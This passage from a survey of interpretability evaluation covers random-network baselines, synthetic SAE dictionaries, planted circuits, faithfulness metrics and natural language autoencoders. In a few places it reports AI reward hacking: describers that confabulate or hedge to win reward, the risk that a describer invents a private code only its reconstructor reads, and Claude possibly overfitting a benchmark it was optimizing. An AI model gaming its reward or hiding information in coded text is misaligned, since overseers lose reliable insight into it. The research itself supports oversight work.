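*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items in formal mathematics, knowledge graphs and different languages, giving more weight to rare features. The paper set its criterion before comparing the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. The title would stay only if the SAE significantly beat the random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 tests. If the random dictionary came within noise of the SAE on eight or more, the paper would attribute the results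 to the weighting of rare features instead. The SAE won 16 of the 17 comparisons eventually run and tied the other. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's unprocessed activations on every test, so sparsity and weighting alone could not explain the result.

Random directions can still do well against other simple methods. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the frozen-decoder test to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two systems that represent satellite data as lists of numbers. On AlphaEarth, choosing 16 of 1,024 random directions for each pixel explained 78 per cent of the variance, while the 16 best fixed directions, found by principal component analysis, explained 70 per cent. On Tessera, the two methods explained 54 and 52 per cent, while trained SAEs explained about 92 per cent. Comparing SAEs only with fixed directions would have hidden the fact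 that part of their gain on AlphaEarth comes from choosing different directions for each pixel rather than from training.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such baselines should be part of a general statistical approach. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

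The paper produces a similar result with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 film reviews. It correlates many components of the activations with whether each review is positive, and marks the components whose correlation has a p-value below 0.05. About one test in twenty will pass this threshold even when no real correlation exists. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove these findings, but it would not change the fact that a probe on the same random network predicts sentiment better than chance. Random activations still carry information about the words in the review. The right baseline for a probe on a trained network is therefore the accuracy on random networks, not 50 per cent.

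Such a test can be cheap. Suppose researchers apply the same method to $B$ random networks, and $b$ of them score at least as high as the trained one. The usual p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks reaches the trained network's score, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Many methods can be tested without training a new network, since shuffling labels, rotating activations at random or resetting a single block of layers takes little compute. Each choice tests a different alternative. Resetting one block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned, while randomizing the whole network tests whether it depends on training at all.

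*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and treats every explanation as an estimate. Researchers first choose the questions $q$ that the explanation should answer about the network, how often each question counts, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[D\left(q(\text{network}),\,e(q)\right)\right]$$

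where $q(\text{network})$ is the true answer and $e(q)$ is the one the explanation gives. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fits this form. The questions are what the network outputs after each possible swap, an answer is either right or wrong, and IIA equals $1-L$. Written this way, a score comes with a stated scope. Researchers can also report how much it varies between samples and seeds, as they would for any other estimate.

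The framework separates four kinds of failure that a single score can hide. An estimate may be unstable, even the best available explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. Repeated runs reveal instability, and the remaining error $L$ reveals a bad fit. Random baselines help mainly with detecting that the wrong quantity was measured. For instance, they can show that a probe's accuracy mostly reflects information already present in the words.

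The paper describes the third problem as the deepest and calls beating a random network "a low bar". For example, the XOR network has 85 circuits with zero error, which remain tied however badly circuits from random networks do, so a random baseline can't identify the right one. Likewise, for Lee and colleagues' translation neuron, the labels "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" would beat random labels by the same amount.

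When several explanations fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them or asking questions that would distinguish them. Stricter limits on the kinds of explanation allowed may also reduce the number that fit, but researchers should then state their choice of limits as an assumption. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses for later testing.

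## Tests on systems whose correct explanation is known

Random baselines can't show whether high scores go with correct explanations. To test that, researchers need a system whose correct explanation they already know. They can build one, or alter an existing network so that they know at least one fact about its mechanism. Zhou and Shah's planted words were a simple example.

The test is independent because researchers withhold the correct explanation from the method being tested. The method can compute its own comprehensiveness or explained variance, but not how closely its explanation matches a planted mechanism. For instance, researchers can give a sparse autoencoder (SAE) activations built from a fixed set of directions without giving it the directions.

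### Recovering a known dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations that have exactly the structure SAEs assume:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

The features $f_i$ are 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The switch $b_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the feature's strength. On average, 20 features are active at once. Each SAE had room for 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so it could represent the correct dictionary.

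To measure recovery, the researchers compared each true feature with the most similar direction $d_j$ in the SAE's dictionary:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i)=\max_j\ \cos(f_i,d_j)$$

Some similarity arises by chance. In 100 dimensions, the best match among 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34. Korznikov and colleagues looked for matches above 0.8.

The tests covered four sparse autoencoder designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. TopK uses 20 coefficients for every activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch, so a single activation can use more or fewer than 20. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

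When all features were active equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent.

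The SAEs found the frequent features because the training loss is an average over samples. Missing a feature raises the loss by roughly its squared strength times how often it is active, so missing the rarest feature raises it about 20,000 times less than missing the most common one. With these frequencies, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent, so once an SAE has learned the common features, learning the rest lowers the loss only a little.

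Differences in frequency can't explain the failures in tests where all features were equally common. A more likely reason is that many wrong dictionaries reconstruct the data well. Combinations of 20 directions chosen from 3,200 can approximate most points in a 100-dimensional space, much as random directions did for satellite data.

TopK was trained to reduce the same reconstruction error as the other designs, but with a fixed number of active features for every activation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter constraint leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the version with unequal frequencies, TopK recovered about five times as many features, although explained variance gave no reason to prefer it. Its built-in assumption of a fixed number of active features helped because it suited this data, where the true number was usually close to 20.

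It is unclear whether the advantage carries over to language models. On real activations, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones, so Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success "an artifact of that simplified setup". But they distrust the metrics used in that comparison, so the near tie is weak evidence that TopK has no advantage in finding true features in practice.

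### Correlated features and smaller dictionaries

Real features are unlikely to be independent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its more general parent, such as "dog", is active. Others tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE trained on it.

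Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured recovery in two ways. One pairs SAE directions with true features one to one and averages their similarity. The other, the F1 score, measures how reliably an SAE feature is active on the same inputs as its matching true feature, counting both misses and false alarms. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Simple probes trained with the true labels reached an F1 of 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

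A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but recovered the true features poorly. It picks features one at a time, always taking the direction that best fits what remains unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so their directions overlapped more, the other designs reconstructed less well. Matching Pursuit improved on reconstruction, the target metric, even as its recovery of the true features got worse. It had learned to use accidental overlaps between directions.

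Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. These are their results with 20 active features:

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity of each true feature to its best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Matryoshka came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of recovery. In Korznikov and colleagues' measure, one SAE direction can be the best match for several true features, which one-to-one pairing rules out. Even when researchers know the true features, they have to decide how to grade a partly correct dictionary. The table also qualifies the case against explained variance, which ranked the four designs in the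 same order as recovery did. Explained variance was misleading mainly about how much an SAE had recovered, since an SAE could explain 80 per cent of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.32.

Researchers can also use the synthetic model to test other metrics, as Chanin did in the audit of SAEBench. Sparse probing scores had rank correlations with true recovery of between 0.48 and 0.87, but they approached their maximum while recovery was still incomplete. When the probe could use 16 features, it detected a single true feature with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

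Spurious correlation removal (SCR) was a much worse indicator of recovery. Its correlation with recovery was 0.65 when the test deleted 10 features and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with 10 deletions, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 as Chanin varied the properties of the synthetic model, so how good a metric looks can depend on which synthetic model it is tested on.

### Networks that run a known algorithm

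For circuits, the known explanation is an algorithm built into the network. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, so a method that works on them may not work on trained networks.

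Gupta and colleagues instead train an ordinary-looking network to follow the program. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network, then train for three things at once:

- The network gives the right outputs.
- Swapping the activations of an assigned part between two inputs changes the output as the program predicts.
- Swapping the activations of any unassigned part leaves the output unchanged.

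Networks trained without the last requirement reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even though their unassigned parts still affected the output. *InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers trained with all three requirements. One runs a simplified circuit for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and the rest run Tracr programs.

The test measures how well a method identifies the connections that belong to the planted circuit. The score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests whether connections matter by intervening on them, scored significantly higher than three of the others. It did not differ significantly from the fourth,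 a version of edge attribution patching that estimates each connection's effect by averaging gradients. In random pairings of results, ACDC scored higher than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts to keep, about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison had found these two about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand.

*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, also scores methods this way on *InterpBench*. It needs a different metric for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and other ordinary models, because nobody has a list of their correct connections.

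The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits. They found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them, even if those methods work well on ordinary networks.

The planted answers can also be doubted. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks with swaps, and parts outside the circuit had no effect when they were swapped or replaced by their average activation, but setting them to zero sometimes changed the output. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be "entirely true". The evidence that the network follows the program covers only the kinds of change that somebody has tested.

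### Grading faithfulness metrics with edited models

Editing a model so that the reason for its answer is known can also show whether a faithfulness metric scores the correct explanation higher than an incorrect one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this with pairs of edited language models that give the same answer for different reasons. One edit makes the model treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another makes it treat her as a lawyer. Both models should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first.

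They call their measure causal diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and a set $Z$ of explanation pairs, it is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation $u$ scores higher than the unfaithful one $v$, both judged on the same edited model:

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\left[F(u)>F(v)\right]$$

A coin flip would score 0.5. The main experiments edit a model by putting the false fact in its prompt and use explanations written to match the edit. The tasks are fact checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning.

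Four of the metrics alter a chain of thought and watch the answer. They cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots, insert mistakes or reword it. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three changes should affect it and rewording should not. Another metric, CC-SHAP, tests whether the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 and 9 billion parameters:

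| Metric | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Analogies: Qwen | Analogies: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Several steps: Qwen | Several steps: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
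| Rewording | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

Only rewording scored above 0.5 in all eight columns, and its lead was significant in five. No metric did significantly better than chance on multi-step questions. On fact checking, replacing the reasoning with dots gave the best result for Qwen and the worst for Gemma.

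Two further metrics, for explanations given after the answer, scored between 0 and 0.08. They usually give the faithful and unfaithful explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. So 0.5 is the wrong baseline, and the low results don't show that these metrics rate unfaithful explanations higher. Ties can also lower the other metrics' results. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, not how much its probability moved, the score for dots on Qwen's fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

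The result also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more likely under the edited model than the unfaithful one. It was nearly always more likely in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in the analogy task, perhaps because the models had already learned the capitals that the edits were meant to change. CC-SHAP's highest score, 0.939, comes from the analogy task, where the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are least reliable.

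The same check shows how the test could be gamed. A metric that measured only how unsurprising an explanation is would score close to 1 on fact checking, higher than any metric in the table. But an explanation can be unsurprising because it sounds right, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. So a high diagnosticity score does not prove that a metric measures faithfulness, although a score near 0.5 on successful edits is a good reason to distrust the metric.

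### Published explanations as an answer key

Planting a mechanism in a natural network changes the network, so some researchers use published expert analyses as the correct answers instead. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an automated researcher built on the 2025 language model Claude Opus 4.1. For each part of a circuit, the automated researcher proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a description. GPT-5, another language model, then matched these descriptions to those in six earlier circuit analyses.

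The system often agreed with the experts. A simpler version, which received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run its own experiments, often did too. But on closer inspection, both agreement and disagreement were hard to interpret.

Some disagreements came from errors in the published explanations used as the answer key. One paper had described an attention head, a component that moves information between words, as attending to the previous word. On 150 varied texts, the head attended most to the previous word in only 42 per cent of cases. In another circuit, several heads did not consistently behave as described. An automated system can therefore lose points for describing such a head more accurately than the experts did.

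An explainer can also match the published explanation by remembering it. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the well-known circuit for choosing the right name, along with each head's role. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of recalling the circuit too. The explainer could then copy the answer that an independent check is supposed to withhold. This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, usually avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. For another task, Claude had no evident memory of the paper but guessed a similar algorithm. Researchers have published detailed analyses of only a few simple behaviors, so a good guess is often close to the published answer.

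Haklay and colleagues mixed the system's experimental results with scrambled ones to test how much it relied on evidence. Accuracy hardly changed until more than about 70 per cent of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the system did not produce its descriptions from memory alone. Accuracy may have held steady before that because the system filled gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

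Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a known correct explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The test uses this to score how well a system groups heads by function, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Systems that scored higher also tended to agree more with the experts on the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2, but there was almost no relationship for the same task in Pythia. The test can show that heads belong together, but not whether the description of what they do is correct.

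### From planted systems to natural ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because SAEs that fail on data made to fit their assumptions are unlikely to work on real language models. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for circuits. The argument is strongest when the planted system is easier than a real network in every respect. But a method can fail because of an oddity of the planted system, such as the tiny gradients in *InterpBench*, and still work on ordinary networks.

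Success on these systems is harder to generalize to real language models. Synthetic dictionaries assume that every feature is a straight direction, while some concepts in language models appear to lie on circles or other curves. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so researchers have to guess both when they build a synthetic dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. Their best evidence of realism is that their synthetic model reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well despite poor reconstruction. *InterpBench* networks have realistic weights but are tiny, and each performs a single task.

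A public benchmark can also become a target for optimization. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, by a co-author of the *SynthSAEBench* paper, describes telling Claude to raise SAE scores on the benchmark and leaving it to run experiments in a loop. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, matching probes trained with the true labels. One gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that the co-author had never heard of. Bart Bussmann replied that another group of Claude agents had reached 0.989 by a different method.

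After every run in these experiments, Claude received a score computed from the true dictionary and kept the changes that improved the score. Information about the dictionary therefore reached the design of the SAE, although no SAE received the dictionary itself. The co-author suspects that Claude over-optimized for this one synthetic model. In early tests on language models, the new encoder seemed to break at one setting, and at gentler settings the SAEBench metrics were too noisy to show whether it helped.

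The co-author's next step is to build a collection of synthetic models with different properties. If Claude can see its scores on all of them, the whole collection becomes an optimization target, so some would have to be held out until the design is final.

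## Text explanations measured while they are trained for reconstruction

Production language models have no planted answer to check explanations against. When a network learns to write explanations, researchers can instead save copies of it at intervals during training and score each copy on both the target metric and tests that aren't used in training. If the target metric tracks truth, the other scores should improve with it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, suit this kind of study because their target metric is a single number, explained variance, and their output is English that anyone can compare with the text the model was reading.

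### How an NLA learns to write

An NLA consists of a describer, which describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that text. Both start as copies of the target model, the language model under study, which never changes. The describer has a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was about two thirds of the way through the model in the main Claude NLAs.

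Plain copies fail at this task. The describer has never met an activation from the middle of the network where it expects a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the pair in several steps:

1. They cut texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and lists the four or five features that a model would use to predict the next words.
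2. In a warm start, the describer learns to write Claude's list when it receives the activation. The reconstructor learns to produce the activation when it receives the list.
3. For new activations, nobody supplies a list. The describer writes several descriptions $z$ of the same activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns each into a guess $\hat{h}(z)$. Each description earns the reward $r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$, and training makes the describer more likely to write those that earned more than the others.
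4. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better guesses from the new descriptions.
5. A penalty keeps the describer close to the style it had after the warm start. The penalty grows as the probabilities it gives to each next word move away from their earlier values.

The warm start brings explained variance to about 0.3 or 0.4, and repeating steps 3 to 5 raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises explained variance by roughly the same amount.

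Claude's lists are guesses because Claude sees the text but not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking what a model must be thinking about, and they accept that this introduces unknown biases.

The reward does not depend on whether a description is true. A describer could score well by copying the text the model was reading, or by inventing a code that only the reconstructor can decode. A limit of under 500 tokens prevents it from copying long texts in full, although some descriptions quote whole sentences. The warm start and the penalty discourage a code. In early runs without a warm start, some describers began producing garbled text while explained variance went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimization would probably produce a code even with these safeguards.

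### Anthropic's measurements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at intervals during training, using five tasks for which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose with explained variance for all three models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83 to 86 per cent, so it had learned most of that skill in the warm start. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The scores therefore measure how much information reaches the description, but do not show whether an NLA reveals anything beyond what is in the text.

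The writing got worse during training, and the share of false claims about the text stayed substantial and roughly flat. Claims about themes were the most reliable. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64 per cent of them were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details such as quotations. Even the false claims were usually on topic. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA produced a false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle.

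Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much each deletion hurt reconstruction. Deleting a true claim hurt more on average than deleting a false one, so one might have expected training to reduce confabulation. But deleting a false claim on the right theme hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. For example, naming a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentions may still help the reconstructor by conveying the theme. A describer that lacks the true detail could therefore score higher by guessing a related one than by leaving it out.

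### Useful information and unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training recipe on three open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. A language model then judged the descriptions in three separate roles:

- As a test of usefulness, it read only the description and answered questions about the original text, chose the real continuation from ten candidates, or predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
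- As a test of support, it read the description and the original text, and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- As a test of writing, it read only the description and counted defects such as unfinished sentences and statements that conflict with each other.

The judge could answer many of the usefulness questions from a description that gave only the topic. So Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer after reading the right description with the probability it assigned after reading the other text's description. After the warm start, the correct answer was on average about two to three times as probable with the right description, and within a few hundred training steps this rose to three to eleven times. The descriptions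 had become more specific to their texts, not just better at conveying the topic.

Unsupported claims and writing defects increased too. Lek and colleagues combined them in an index, where $R$ is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, $D$ is the number of writing defects per description, and 0 marks the end of the warm start:

$$I(t)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

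During training, explained variance correlated with this index at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, so these figures do not prove that better reconstruction causes worse descriptions. Lek and colleagues leave open whether reconstruction can improve without the descriptions getting worse.

The index also makes the rise in confabulation look larger than it was. Late in training, each description had 0.71 to 1.00 more writing defects than after the warm start. The trained NLAs had about 1.5 defects per description, so the number had probably about doubled. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, from an already high level. That rise is closer to Anthropic's finding of a flat rate than the correlations suggest. The two studies also used different models and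 judges, and Lek and colleagues counted claims that the text doesn't support as well as those it contradicts.

One of their examples is a description that is both informative and wrong. The original text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description conveys that the sentence gives someone's real name, but it offers three different names, all invented.

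### Information that the reward misses

Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the reward itself. The activations and the reconstructor's guesses all have length 1, so only their direction matters. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that could have led to the description $z$. The lowest expected error that any reconstructor can reach is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-u\rVert^2\mid z\right]=2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

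Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no description, the four directions average to zero and the expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" leaves right and left, which also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the description does not improve the reward. The description "right or up" also leaves two directions, but their average has a length of about 0.71, so the error falls to about 0.59. The reward therefore favors "right or up", even though both descriptions contain the same amount of information.

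In Flow-NLA, their alternative, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right and the noise has moved the copy to a point midway between right and up. Without a description, the best guess is a compromise between the two. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can correctly choose right. The new reward sums the reconstructor's performance over many noise levels, and "horizontal" now earns credit for halving the possibilities.

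The table compares the NLAs that Anthropic released with Lek and colleagues' own, trained with the standard reward or with Flow-NLA. The first three columns measure usefulness, in per cent:

| Model and training | Questions about the text | Real continuation | Model's behavior | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, released | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6% | 2.45 |
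| Qwen, standard | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, released | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma, standard | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, standard | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness and reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points, which shows that explanations can be highly useful with less confabulation. The four-directions example explains why the old reward misses information, but not why the new one leads to fewer false claims. The new reward doesn't require claims to be true either, and most claims still lacked support.

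### When further training stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that usefulness does not keep rising either. They trained NLAs for Qwen3 8B with four versions of the recipe, using three random seeds for each, and averaged the results of the twelve runs. Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 training steps. The scores then diverged, although the reconstruction reward kept improving until training ended at step 500.

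Two scores declined. One was for dating book excerpts written between 1700 and 1920. The other was for a test in which Qwen has to answer a mathematics problem immediately, and a judge checks whether the description mentions a plausible method of solving it. Scores stayed flat for guessing the age of a blog's author and for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The two scores that kept rising for most of training measure whether the description reveals a word the model has learned to keep secret, and whether it reveals a concept that researchers have added to the model's activations.

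Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different reason for each pattern. Scores may stay flat because the activation contains little more to report. They may decline because the information, though present, contributes little to reconstruction, so text that contributes more replaces it in a description of limited length. Where scores are still rising, the describer may not have finished learning. If these explanations are correct, explained variance is a useful guide early in training and a poor one later, and when it becomes poor depends on what someone wants to find out.

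The test with the misleading hint is an especially independent check. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether its answer changed. A describer that only summarized the text could not determine whether the hint had changed Qwen's answer, because that depends on how Qwen would have answered without it.

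The descriptions also contained information that Qwen had picked up from the text but could not easily report when asked. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was better at identifying an author's age, native language or historical period from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the evidence.

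For the final 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing then added a language model judge, rewarding claims it could verify from the text and penalizing those it found false. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was lower sensitivity to added concepts. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague claims are rarely false, so the describer could avoid penalties by saying less. The judge can also assess only claims about the text, which a reader could have checked anyway.

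### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction forced descriptions to be true, a describer that started out writing falsehoods should learn to stop. An experiment that Lek and colleagues cite tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers asked Claude for false statements related to each text and used these for the warm start. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. These are the results for that NLA and for one with a normal warm start:

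| Warm start | Explained variance after warm start | Explained variance at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two NLAs had almost equal explained variance, the target metric, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. A reader could not tell from explained variance alone which NLA had learned from false descriptions. Training made that NLA's descriptions very slightly more truthful and the other NLA's much less truthful.

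The false descriptions still carried information about the text, which helps explain how they could work. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when instructed to make everything false. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. False statements may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to recognize. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data, and its normal NLA was already far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, so the gap could be smaller for larger models.

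Training did remove some of what the warm start put in. In another version, Claude ended every description with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The describer copied this at first, but the sentence disappeared from all its descriptions within 100 of about 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. When the researchers instead told Claude to weave a love of Carthage into its descriptions, only 0.6 per cent of the describer's descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Training for reconstruction therefore offers some protection against a fixed bias unrelated to the activation, but much less against falsehoods that vary with the text.

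### Steps of mental arithmetic

Claims about the text are easy to check, but people use NLAs to learn about processing that the text does not show. Researchers can use arithmetic to test claims about that processing. Bazzani and Mossing's mathematics test resembles an earlier one in which researchers gave three open models about 900 competition problems and required immediate answers. The researchers then checked whether the description of the last activation before each answer contained a sensible method and the right intermediate values.

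In one of the best cases, Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But such coherent reasoning was rare. The description pointed fairly clearly to a mistake that would explain the answer for only 2 of Gemma's 763 wrong answers.

Even in the good cases, a describer that can recover the problem and the answer from the activation could make up plausible steps to connect them. The researchers found that real descriptions gave no better reconstructions than ones invented from the problem and the answer. On this evidence, the reconstruction score is no reason to believe the described steps. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a single fixed vector was closer to the activations on these problems than the NLA's reconstructions were, so the NLA's good explained variance on ordinary text did not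 carry over to these problems.

A smaller experiment looked at how Qwen multiplies. Qwen writes the answer to 7 × 24 = 168 one digit at a time, and the description before each digit mentioned a different multiplication: 9 × 12 = 108 before the 1, 2 × 8 = 16 before the 6 and 12 × 14 = 168 before the 8. The product in the description had the right digit in the right place in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenter shuffled the descriptions.

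The pattern looks like an algorithm, but the describer is a full language model that can multiply, so it may have done some of the calculation itself. A linear probe on the layer the describer read identified the next digit only 50.8 per cent of the time. Swapping activations between problems at that layer had little effect on the answer, and the effect became large only two to four layers later. Both results suggest that Qwen had not finished the calculation by the layer the describer read.

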